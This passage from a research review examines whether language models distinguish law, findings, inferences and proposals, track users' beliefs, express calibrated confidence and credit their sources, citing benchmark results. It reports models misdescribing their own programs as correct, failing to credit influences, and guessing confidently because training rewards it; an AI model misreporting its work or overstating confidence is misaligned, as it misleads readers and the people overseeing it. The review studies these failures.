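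Reported speech caused difficulties here too. Elon Musk's remark that Starship would land on Mars counts as a fact without a source, because the sentence mainly reports that Musk said it. An official's promise that the US Environmental Protection Agency's public voice would reflect a new administration counts as a fact with the official as its source. Both speakers were talking about the future, but under the four claim types each sentence would be an empirical finding about what somebody said.

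The three schemes correspond only roughly to the four claim types:

| Claim type | Park and Cardie | Goldin and colleagues | Mor-Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established law | fact | current laws or rules of operation | fact, with or without a source |
| Empirical finding | fact or testimony | quantity, correlation or causation, personal experience | fact, with or without a source |
| Inference | no label of its own | prediction, but no label for other inferences | fact without a source, if worded as one |
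| Proposal | policy | probably irrealis mood | left out as non-factual |

The schemes handle inference worst. In the parliamentary scheme, "correlation or causation" covers both a study's result and a politician's guess about why prices rose. Statements about bills would also be hard to label usefully in all three schemes. "The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips" is a fact about a bill, but readers couldn't tell from the label "fact" whether the requirement is in force.

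### How well models apply the labels

Park and Cardie published their labels without testing a model on them. Goldin and colleagues tested several models, but only on whether a sentence was worth checking, was not worth checking, or made no factual claim. They gave 56 single-claim sentences to GPT-4 and GPT-4o and compared the answers with the majority vote of the three linguists.

Given only the label names, GPT-4 labelled 17 of the 56 sentences correctly, about what random guessing among three labels would give. With definitions and four real examples of each label, it got 34 right, or 61%. A much smaller Hebrew model, first adapted to Knesset text and then trained on the labelled sentences, got 44 right, or 79%. The linguists matched the majority label on an average of about 86% of these sentences, though each linguist's own label counted towards that majority.

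With so few sentences, the 79% could easily be off by ten points, but the same model scored 77% on a separate set of 488. This suggests that a few thousand labelled sentences can teach a small model a fairly subjective distinction. The weak GPT results are a poor guide to today's general models, which are far more capable. Adding examples probably still helps, so anyone who asks a model to apply the four claim types should include some.

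Mor-Lan and colleagues trained several small models to apply the news labels. The best, Gemma 2 9B, had an average F1 score of 0.73 across 18 tags, some of them rare. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model marks the wrong words or misses the right ones. A tool at this level could help an editor find sentences that lack a source, but it would miss some and flag others wrongly.

The most relevant recent test comes from the research institute RAND. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) wrote claims about policy reports and asked AI systems to classify how faithful each claim was to its report. The systems had to choose among six categories rather than between true and false. The categories were meant to capture such things as unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and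 conflicting opinions. Accuracy was between 48% and 54%. If the six categories were equally common, guessing would get about 17%, so the systems had some ability to do the task but were wrong about half the time.

The low scores are a bad sign for policy drafting, because separating what a report states from what a reader infers from it is much like separating a finding from an inference. But the scores come from baseline systems, and the researchers recommend trying newer reasoning models. The categories also don't separate findings from recommendations. A claim can repeat either one faithfully, so a system could score well and still present a report's recommendation as a finding.

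### A claim and somebody's belief in it

"The tariff will raise prices" and "The minister believes that the tariff will raise prices" need different checks. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, built a benchmark called KaBLE to test whether models can distinguish such claims. It puts 1,000 statements, half true and half false, into 13 kinds of question. One kind asks whether the statement is true. Another has the user say "I believe that X" and then ask "Do I believe that X?" The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer is yes whether or not X is true, because the user has just stated that belief.

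When a user stated a false belief and asked whether they held it, models often answered no or undeterminable. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to a Nature Asia press release of the same title (2025), the models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

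Models improved much more at spotting false statements than at acknowledging that someone believes them. Models released before May 2024 correctly judged 71.5% of false statements, and later models correctly judged 91.5%. The older models were 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and the later models were still 34.3% less likely to do so.

The problem nearly disappeared when the belief was someone else's. With "Mary believes that X", the newer models lost only 1.6% in accuracy when X was false. They could apparently recognise that a person can believe something untrue, so it is unclear why they failed when that person was the user.

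### Is it confusion or inability?

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, think the models misunderstand the task and answer whether X is true when asked whether the user believes it. Nguyen and Salim tested ten open-weight models on the same 1,000 statements but replaced "believe" with 18 other expressions. The gap between accuracy on true and false statements was 28 points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain".

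For "I seriously doubt", the gap reversed, to about −14 points. This fits their explanation well. If a user doubts something true, a model that checks facts will find the doubt mistaken and may then deny that the user has it. So the models seem to reject whichever attitude doesn't fit the facts.

The reasoning that the models wrote before answering also supports this. In 43% of sampled responses, the models mainly checked whether the statement was true. On false statements, those responses were right 25% of the time, while the others were right 76% of the time. This correlation doesn't show that fact-checking caused the errors, because some questions may both invite fact-checking and be harder to answer correctly. Nguyen and Salim therefore added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table shows average accuracy on false statements.

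| The user's words | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

An instruction not to fact-check can't give a model an ability it lacks, so most of the original errors must have had another cause. The instruction also helped the smaller models. With "I am 80% confident", the five largest models each scored at least 73% without the instruction, so the other five averaged at most 41%. When Nguyen and Salim added the instruction, those five must have averaged at least 63% for the overall score to reach 81.5%.

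However, the test is very easy because the right answer is always yes, and a model can find it by detecting that the question repeats the statement. An instruction not to check facts could therefore just push models towards yes. Nguyen and Salim controlled for this in a separate experiment that made models pay less attention to the statement while answering. Llama 3.1 8B then acknowledged false beliefs 71% of the time, up from 59%. Its accuracy at judging the same kind of statement false fell only from 83% to 80%, so it had not just become more likely to say yes. But the intervention had little or mixed effect on the other nine models, and there was no similar control for the instruction itself. A better test would include questions whose right answer is no, such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" Nguyen and Salim leave this for future work.

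Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. Many philosophers hold that a person can seem to remember something that never happened but cannot actually remember it. On that view, a model is arguably right to answer no to "Do I vaguely remember that X?" when X is false. This could explain part of the largest gap, but not the nearly equal one for "I am certain".

These failures therefore seem to come mainly from confusion about the task. Inability may still contribute to failures when a model must track several people's beliefs through a long document. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open-weight models in which larger models were more sensitive to what the text implied about a person's knowledge. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed models, and all their questions were single exchanges.

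### Reporting an agency's position

A memo on the chip rule may have to report the Bureau of Industry and Security's position on whether some earlier data-centre arrangements were legal. If the memo leaves out the Bureau's name, it presents the agency's view as established law. If the model softens the Bureau's position because its own reading of the law differs, the memo misleads readers about what the Bureau will try to enforce.

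The KaBLE results suggest that the second error is less likely when the memo concerns an outside agency, because models handled other people's false beliefs well. The risk is greater when the agency's own staff use the model. An official might write "We believe the rule already covers subsidiaries", and the model might correct that view instead of recording it. None of these experiments used "we", so this is an extrapolation from the results for "I".

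The first error, adopting the agency's view, has a different cause. Du, Wastl and colleagues (*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, 2026) took 3,462 simple facts, such as the capital of France, and worded a false version of each in 19 ways. They put one of these statements before a question and counted a model as persuaded only if it then accepted the false answer and rejected the true one. Across 16 models, appeals to authority ("According to the World Factbook…") were among the more persuasive forms, and belief reports ("My brother believes…") were among the less persuasive.

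This is awkward for policy writing, where "according to the agency" is the standard way to report a view without endorsing it. A model that reads the phrase may be more inclined to treat what follows as true, and then to repeat it later in the memo without the attribution, as Copilot did with the White House's account of its tariffs. "The Bureau believes" might be safer than "according to the Bureau", but the experiment can't settle that, because a brother and a reference book differ in authority as well as in the grammar used to cite them, and Du and colleagues did not pair an agency with "believes". They also tested only models with at most 30 billion parameters, and in two of the three model families the larger models were harder to persuade.

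A drafter can reduce both risks by splitting the work into two steps. First, the model states the agency's position and attributes it to the agency, without assessing it. Then the model compares that position with the evidence and labels its conclusion as an inference. The ban on fact-checking should apply only to the first step, since Nguyen and Salim warn that it could suppress legitimate corrections. Nobody has tested this procedure on real memos.

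### From reading to writing

A model that can label someone else's sentence still has to choose suitable words for its own. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, used controlled stories to test whether models know which expressions, such as "must have" or "might have", suit which evidence. The models' performance was "limited and not robust", so an "apparently" in a model's draft may not reflect any difference in the evidence.

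Models also have the vocabulary for hedging. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) separates genuine signs of what a writer's knowledge rests on from "performed" ones, which only give an impression of hesitation. Performed signs were about twice as dense in model-written texts as in texts by either experts or non-experts. A classifier that counted hedges would therefore overestimate how cautious model-written texts are.

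Another, more basic difference is that the wording of someone else's sentence gives the model a clue to its type, whereas the model chose the wording of its own sentence and may have chosen it wrongly. Suppose it has written "The rule is widening the gap" after reading only forecasts. A model that goes by the wording will label this as an empirical finding, which makes the overstatement worse. To label it correctly, the model has to compare the sentence with its sources and notice that none of them reports a measurement.

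A model that can make a distinction may not use it during another task, as the tests on Chinese civil judgments showed. Similarly, a model could score well at recognising claim types and then fail to use them when drafting.

Asking the model how it reached a conclusion may not help much either. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) warn that a forecasting model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect the evidence behind its forecast. If the same is true of policy drafts, a model might attribute a sentence to a document when it had inferred it, and an editor would have to open the document to find out.

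## Do a model's expressions of confidence match what it knows?

A model's expressions of confidence only loosely match what it knows. Models tend to hedge when they are less sure, but the same word can stand for different degrees of certainty on different subjects, and most models are poor at reporting whether an answer depended on something the user supplied. To mark claims honestly, a model has to recognise when no source states a claim, so that it can label the claim an inference, and it needs some measure of how sure it is, so that it can add "probably" where appropriate.

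Researchers in this field use "confidence" to mean the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, which an intelligence analyst would call likelihood. The experiments on confidence words don't test whether a model can judge the quality of its evidence.

### Calibration and faithfulness

A model is calibrated if, whenever it states a confidence of p, the share of those claims that turn out to be true is also p:

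P(claim is true | stated confidence = p) = p

Suppose a model marks 100 claims "likely", which its readers take to mean 70%. If 70 of them hold, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 62 hold, it is overconfident by 8 points. Suppose it also marks 50 claims "almost certain", which readers take to mean 97%, and 41 of those hold. That is 82%, so here the gap is 15 points. The usual summary figure is an average of the gaps, weighted by the number of claims at each level:

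Expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of claims at level k, N is the total, aₖ is the share that held and cₖ is the stated confidence. For this model the error is (100/150 × 8) + (50/150 × 15), or about 10 points.

The ten forecasts in one policy paper are too few to judge a model's calibration. If 70% of the claims a model calls "likely" are true in the long run, between 61 and 79 out of 100 will usually hold, but in a sample of ten, the number could easily be anywhere from four to ten.

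Faithfulness is how closely the confidence a model expresses in a claim matches its internal confidence, whether or not the claim is true. Researchers usually estimate internal confidence by asking the model the same question many times. If two of 20 further answers contradict a claim, the model's estimated confidence in it is 1 − 2/20, or 90%.

A model can be faithful without being calibrated. Suppose a model without a search tool learned the old EU AI Act deadline for high-risk systems in training, and says "certainly 2 August 2026" 20 times out of 20. Its wording matches its internal confidence, but its answer is wrong because the EU has since postponed the deadline. If the model treats every outdated date this way, it is badly calibrated.

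A model can also be calibrated without being faithful. Suppose it puts "probably" in front of every claim and is right 70% of the time. When resampled, it might give the same answer every time on some claims and split evenly on others, but readers see the same word on all of them and can't tell which to check.

Current models do not express their confidence very faithfully. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the best of them at 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means that the decisiveness of the wording is unrelated to internal confidence. Most such scores come from final answers to questions. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the measurement to long reasoning traces, which earlier methods couldn't handle.

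### Does "fairly certain" keep its meaning?

Readers could cope with a model that used "perhaps" in an unusual way if it did so consistently. Someone could then publish a table converting that model's terms into probabilities, much as Sherman Kent did for his colleagues.

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a table would work. They gave seven models seven sets of questions, including sets on medicine, mathematics and US court holdings. They defined a phrase's meaning as the share of answers containing it that were right. If a model's "fairly certain" answers were right 80% of the time on the practice questions, "fairly certain" meant 80% for that model.

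These meanings were off by an average of 8.2 points on new questions from the same set and 17.7 points on questions from a different set. Even the order of the phrases changed between sets, and the correlation between a model's rankings averaged 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The cause seems to be that models don't adjust their wording enough when a subject is hard. How often a model was right when it used a given phrase rose and fell with its accuracy on the whole question set (average correlation 0.76). A table of each phrase's accuracy on easy questions would therefore overstate how reliable a model's "fairly certain" is on harder ones, which is a worry for anyone who tests a model on general knowledge and then uses it for regulation. Asking for percentages instead made little difference on average, with an error of 16.6 points. GPT-4o was an exception, with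 an error of 7.6 points for percentages and 11.8 for phrases, though the two were measured on different question sets.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied faithfulness, or whether a model's uncertainty phrases match its internal confidence. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They defined a phrase's meaning as the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contained it, estimated by resampling. These meanings were again fairly stable within a task and less stable across tasks. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 0.11 within a task to 0.26 across tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

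Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much steadier, rising only from 0.08 to 0.12. But its phrases all corresponded to much the same internal confidence, so none of them could be far off.

Most models did rank their phrases in a similar order from one task to the next. Much of this agreement came from sentences with no hedge at all, which Liu and Cohan had counted as a kind of phrase. These are five models for which they give the agreement with and without such sentences:

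| Model | Agreement in ranking, unhedged sentences included | Unhedged sentences left out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

So most of these models separate hedged from unhedged sentences fairly consistently, but not "perhaps" from "probably". An editor could reasonably treat any hedge as a sign that a sentence needs checking, without reading much into which hedge it is. The absence of a hedge is weaker evidence that a sentence doesn't need checking, as the AI Act example shows.

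*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 attached to 17 phrases, such as "likely" and "we doubt", with those given by 123 people in an earlier survey. GPT-4 differed from people on 12 of the phrases. Its median for "likely" was 15 percentage points away from the human median, more than half the width of the American intelligence directive's band for that word. GPT-4 and the people surveyed agreed on "almost certain" and "about even". GPT-4's figure for "we doubt" also moved by 40 points when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English. Both models are long out of date, so anyone who uses a model to translate forecasts should repeat the test on a current one.

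### Real and performed hesitancy

*Saying More Than They Know* compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four language models, and found that the models performed hesitancy more than people did. The models' essays had 0.114 performed markers per sentence, compared with just under 0.06 for each human group. The models also left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with under 3% for experts.

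The study uses wording alone to classify hesitancy as genuine or performed. It counts words such as "may", "probably" and "suggests", and phrases that name a source, as genuine. It counts remarks that a matter is "deeply nuanced" or that "it depends on how one defines causation" as performed, because they don't say what the uncertainty is or where it comes from. That is a fair complaint about style, but it doesn't establish that the hesitancy was performed. A writer can use "deeply nuanced" sincerely, and a model can add "may" to a claim that it would repeat 20 times out of 20. A language model did the sorting, without a systematic check against human readers, and the study didn't measure how confident the essay-writing models were.

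The comparison was also uneven. The human essays came from magazines and websites, while the models had instructions to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. The study suggests that this instruction reduced performed hesitancy, but it could just as well have increased it, since a model told to show uncertainty may use stock phrases.

A better test is to sample the model's answer to the same question many times. If the model hedges a conclusion but never contradicts it across samples, the hedge doesn't reflect any uncertainty that the test can measure. Until someone runs that test on these essays, the safer reading is that models use more empty phrases than people do, meaning phrases that an editor can delete without losing any information about the evidence.

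### Can a model tell where an answer came from?

In the AI Act example, a note that the date came from the model's training and not from a current text would have helped the reader more than any hedge. To write such a note, the model must be able to identify where its answer came from.

The most direct test is to remove a source and see whether the answer changes. Suppose an official writes, "I think the chip rule covers subsidiaries. Does it?" and the model answers yes. This is a second opinion only if the model would have answered yes without seeing the official's view; otherwise, it just repeats that view. The reply looks the same in both cases unless the model indicates whether its answer depended on what the official thought.

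Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Did the Model Use That?* with trivia and common misconceptions. They gave each model a question with a suggested answer, and asked it to end its reply with a line naming the information it had relied on, or "none". Then they asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as an influence if the model had adopted the suggested answer but gave it at most once without the suggestion. They counted it as having no influence if the model had not adopted the answer, or gave it at least three times without the suggestion. They left out the cases in between.

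Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing would score 0.50. Nine of them credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. GPT-5.5 had the best balance, at 55% and 23% respectively.

Retrieved passages can produce the opposite error. When Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passages that argued for a wrong answer, it credited the passage even when it would have given the same answer without it. In a policy paper, this error matters less than a missing credit, because readers mostly want to know whether the cited regulation supports the sentence, and that doesn't depend on whether the model already knew the rule. The error matters more when someone counts the paper as independent confirmation of a source.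 Fine-tuning on examples of correct credit raised Qwen3-8B's score on user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86, so models seem able to learn to credit their sources correctly.

A model can also fail to recognise words it produced itself. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models a memory test from psychology, using pairs of words in which either the experimenters or the model supplied the second word. When asked straight away who had supplied it, the models recognised their own words every time. When asked only after a whole list of pairs, they correctly identified 48% of their own words and 66% of the supplied ones, where guessing would score 50%. Without feedback on their answers, they attributed most of their own words to the user, identifying only 38% correctly. Their confidence ratings were no higher for right answers than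 for wrong ones.

These models were fairly small or old, and word pairs are very different from policy analysis. Still, the same error would be serious in a long drafting session. A model could guess that a rule will delay Chinese developers, then later treat the delay as something the analyst had told it. The guess would then appear in the draft as a finding, with no document to support it.

It is even harder to tell whether a model is drawing on its training or on retrieved text, because it may have learned the same document in training, and its output can look identical either way. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared the internal activity of each of nine open models with and without a passage in its input, and used the change to guess whether the passage had been in its training data. Given one passage from the training data and one from outside it,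 the method ranked them correctly 71% to 95% of the time. Methods based only on how predictable the passage was ranked them correctly 55% to 60% of the time.

This method falls well short of a provenance mark, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. It detects whether the model could have recalled a passage, not whether it did so in a given sentence. They also treated Wikipedia text from after February 2018 as new to the models, which is doubtful because models released in 2024 had probably trained on much of it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) describes related experiments in which researchers used a model's internal signals to detect, and even change, whether it followed the supplied text or its memory. That work left unclear whether an unaltered model uses those signals to choose between the two.

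A model may also have learned where a claim came from but include that in its answer only when the question is about the source. *Epistemic Goggles* (2026) planted content in a model along with a frame giving the content's epistemic status. When the model was asked whether the content was real, its answers gave the provenance almost every time, but they did so much less often when it was simply rebutting the claim. Instructing a model to state the source of each sentence might therefore elicit provenance that a general request for a paper would not.

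None of these experiments covers the case that matters most for marking inferences, in which a model writes a draft from several documents and must label each sentence as stated in the documents or inferred from them. A test could use invented documents so that nothing in the draft could come from the model's memory.

### Claims about the model's own work

Drafts can also include claims about the model's own work, such as that it "compares outcomes before and after the rule". Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, checked such claims against the work. They asked 11 models to write programs that predict risk, such as the risk that a child comes to harm if a hotline worker does not investigate a report. Past records include children who did get an investigation and help, so a program that learns from all the records predicts risk under past practice. This can make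 a child look safer than they would be without help.

Zhang and Coston called a response misleading if it wrongly stated that its program estimated the intended risk, or if its explanation misdescribed the program. They tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. When prompts explained how the decisions affected the outcomes, 8.1% of responses from the first group were misleading (131 of 1,619), compared with 0.15% from the second (2 of 1,350).

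The drop is real, but it is weaker evidence of better self-knowledge than it seems. Under those prompts the newer models wrote the right program in 1,345 of 1,350 cases, and five wrong programs are too few to show whether they misreport wrong programs at a lower rate than the first group. The first group wrote about 580 wrong programs and claimed that 129 of them, more than a fifth, estimated the right thing.

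The prompts without guidance are more informative about the newer models, because these models wrote a wrong program in 296 of 450 responses to them. Only five of the 450 responses were misleading, partly because a response that made no claim about its target counted as hedged. But in 167 cases the newer models mentioned the problem without fixing it, and in 109 of those they explicitly warned that the program did not estimate the intended risk. A policy reader would want this behaviour, and a model can show it even when it can't do the analysis properly.

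The 0.15% figure also depends on a language-model judge that missed some errors. In a check of 105 responses from the newer models, a human found three inaccurate explanations (about 3%) and the judge found none. An inaccurate explanation counts as misleading only if the response also claims success, so the true rate of misleading responses may be below 3%, but it could be several times 0.15%.

Zhang and Coston also asked the first group of models how confident they were that their choice of records avoided the distortion. The models could reply that their approach didn't attempt this. When asked for a percentage, they gave that reply for 75% of the wrong programs and 13% of the right ones, so the reply helped distinguish wrong programs from right ones, although the question itself pointed to the flaw. When the models instead chose from phrases such as "somewhat confident", 331 of the 1,260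 responses switched from that reply to a level of confidence. The two questions also differed slightly in other wording. Developers of a drafting tool that asks a model for its confidence should therefore use one form of the question consistently and test that form.

### Does a model have anything to report?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, would regard much of this research as misconceived. In their view, a language model chooses each word using learned probabilities and has no beliefs that it could be more or less sure of. It ranks continuations by how likely they are, which is different from judging whether they are true. They conclude that models "lack metacognition entirely", and that when a model writes "I'm not sure", the words reflect no internal signal. Better calibration would not resolve their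 main worry, which is that a fluent, finished answer lets the reader skip the work of judging, even when the answer is accurate.

An editor can accept much of this and still use the marks. A barometer has no beliefs about the weather, but anyone can count how often it rains after the needle drops. An editor can likewise count how often a model's "probably" claims turn out to be true, or how often a source the model credits actually changed its answer. Zhou and colleagues take this approach and do not claim that their models introspect.

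The claim that models have no internal signal at all also looks too strong. When a model is asked the same question repeatedly, its answers agree more on some subjects than on others, and the confidence of its wording weakly tracks that agreement. Fine-tuning taught small models to report an influence they had previously left out, even when their agreement with the user did not reveal it. None of this amounts to belief in the human sense, but a mark only needs information related to a claim's truth or source.

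The sceptics are more convincing about the limits of a reliability score. A score holds only under the conditions of the test, and the meaning of "fairly certain" changed with the subject. A human analyst who writes "probably" can defend the word when questioned. A model can also produce a defence, but that defence is more output that needs its own test.

One reason to prefer marks that describe the evidence over marks that describe the model is that an editor can check them without knowing what goes on inside the model. If a model writes "I am fairly confident that the gap will widen," the reader has to trust that the model has this confidence, and it may not. "None of the cited sources measures the gap after the rule took effect" can also be wrong, but an editor can find out by opening the sources.

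## How can a model be trained to mark its claims?

Developers can train a model to state how sure it is. In experiments, this works well on the kind of question used in training and less well on others. Nobody appears to have trained a model on all four claim types in policy writing, so the case for doing so depends on these related results. Prompting is an easier alternative to training. Singha Roy and colleagues more than halved the share of overstated conclusions just by giving models the full source documents and asking for calibrated claims.

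### Why ordinary training rewards confident guessing

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam that doesn't penalise guessing. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who choose between models by such scores will prefer a model that guesses when unsure over an equally capable one that answers "I don't know". A search tool doesn't change this, because guessing still scores better whenever the search fails to settle the question.

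Some errors start earlier, in pre-training. Kalai and colleagues predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The start date of an obscure regulation is like a birthday, since a model can't work it out from anything else it has read.

Training on human ratings adds to the pressure on models to sound confident. Developers often collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and reward the language model for answers that the second model rates highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the second model learns the same preference.

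Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then gains p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) This teaches a model when not to answer, but a policy writer more often needs it to state the claim and mark its epistemic status correctly.

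### What developers ask for in writing

The incentives conflict with what developers ask of their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". It says Claude's uncertainty should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. It also rules out giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, which it calls "epistemic cowardice". Hedging every sentence in a paper to avoid controversy would therefore break the rules.

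These honesty rules concern confidence and do not require Claude to distinguish law from findings or proposals. They also apply only to sincere assertions, so if a user asks for a persuasive essay, Claude may write one that doesn't reflect its own view, perhaps with a caveat. Many policy papers are commissioned to argue for a position, and their readers never see the instruction to argue for it.

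OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The February 2025 version includes the rule "Express uncertainty" at the "guideline" level, according to a list in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars customisation from overriding any principle above guideline level. If the rule is still a guideline, a company that builds a drafting tool could apparently replace it with a request for an assured tone. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests OpenAI has since published of how well its models follow the document.

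### Learning from marked text

The simplest method is to train a model on many texts that already contain marks. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a body of machine-written training text based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. For much of it, a helper model received a question, the passage that answers it and a related passage, and wrote a reasoning trace (the working that comes before the answer) and then the answer. The traces mark uncertain steps with one symbol and certain ones with another. In about a fifth of the examples, the right response was a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything.

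The researchers asked four models trained on this text what they knew about 500 of the topics, and compared each claim in the answers with the topic's Wikipedia article. They then grouped the answers by which symbol was more common in the trace.

| Model size (parameters) | Claims the article supported, mostly "certain" trace | Claims the article supported, mostly "uncertain" trace |
|---|---|---|
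| 56 million | 17% | 17% |
| About 350 million | 35% | 25% |
| About 600 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion, about 1 billion active at a time | 50% | 41% |

The three larger models also made 15% to 20% fewer claims after an uncertain trace. The smallest learned to make 9% fewer, even though its marks were unrelated to the accuracy of its claims.

This is a weak signal, because even after a mostly "certain" trace, the article supported at most half of a model's claims. The symbols also appear only in the trace, so a reader who sees only the answer gets no mark. The helper model could see the passage when it chose the symbols, so they can't reflect what another model would later remember. The trained models may have learned which subjects tend to be uncertain, which is useful but is not the same as checking their own knowledge.

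The models learned something about where their knowledge ends. The largest model declined to answer on 67% of 600 topics outside its training text, compared with 20% of topics inside it. A model of similar active size trained on web text declined on only 7% of the outside topics. But when the models answered, the web-trained model was right more often, probably because it had read about more of the topics. Of the claims that the article could settle, the web-trained model got 81% right and the largest model got 62% right.

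A model should learn to mark claim types from examples better than it learns to mark confidence. An expert's "probably" reflects what that expert knows, and a model that copies the word may know more or less. Whether a measure is a bill doesn't depend on who describes it, and whether a sentence is a finding or an inference depends on the sources, so the label stays correct for any model that has the same sources.

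### Rewarding honest probabilities

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for the probability it states. Suppose a claim is true with probability q and the model states p. Let y be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it doesn't, and let the reward be −(p − y)². On average the model receives

−[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²] = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the model states. The term before it is zero when p equals q and negative otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. If q is 70%, stating 70% scores −0.21 on average, stating 50% scores −0.25 and stating 95% scores about −0.27.

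The error must be squared, because with a reward of −|p − y| the average would be −0.7 + 0.4p in this example, and the model would do best by claiming to be 100% sure. Statisticians call a rule proper if reporting your true confidence gives the best average score. The squared version, known as the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule.

The same rule works for claim types. The model states four probabilities that add up to 1, one each for law, finding, inference and proposal. The outcome is the reference label, the claim type that human experts assign, which counts as 1 for that type and 0 for the others. The reward is

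−[(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + (p₃ − y₃)² + (p₄ − y₄)²]

and its average is highest when each stated probability equals the share of experts who would choose that type. Suppose 70% of experts would call a sentence an inference and 30% a finding. A model that states 70% and 30% earns −0.42 on average, while one that puts everything on "inference" earns −0.60. It can therefore learn that a sentence is disputed instead of having to pick a side.

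*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines the usual point for a right answer with the squared penalty. When the model states its true probability q of being right, its average reward is q². This grows with q, so the model has no reason to choose a worse answer just because its probability is easier to state accurately. The logarithmic rule, the other well-known proper rule, lacks this safeguard. With natural logarithms, a model that is less than about 65% sure of its best answer would score better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0%.

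A model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 20,000 questions that each require combining two paragraphs. The text supplied with each question contained both paragraphs, one or neither. When a paragraph is missing, the task resembles writing a policy draft without one of its sources.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind of question | Calibration error, six other question sets |
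|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Same, plus a separate model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and honest probabilities | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, too much for an editor to rely on it. Ordinary training left more than twice that error, which was worse than no training at all. A developer who wants calibrated marks in policy papers will probably have to train on policy papers.

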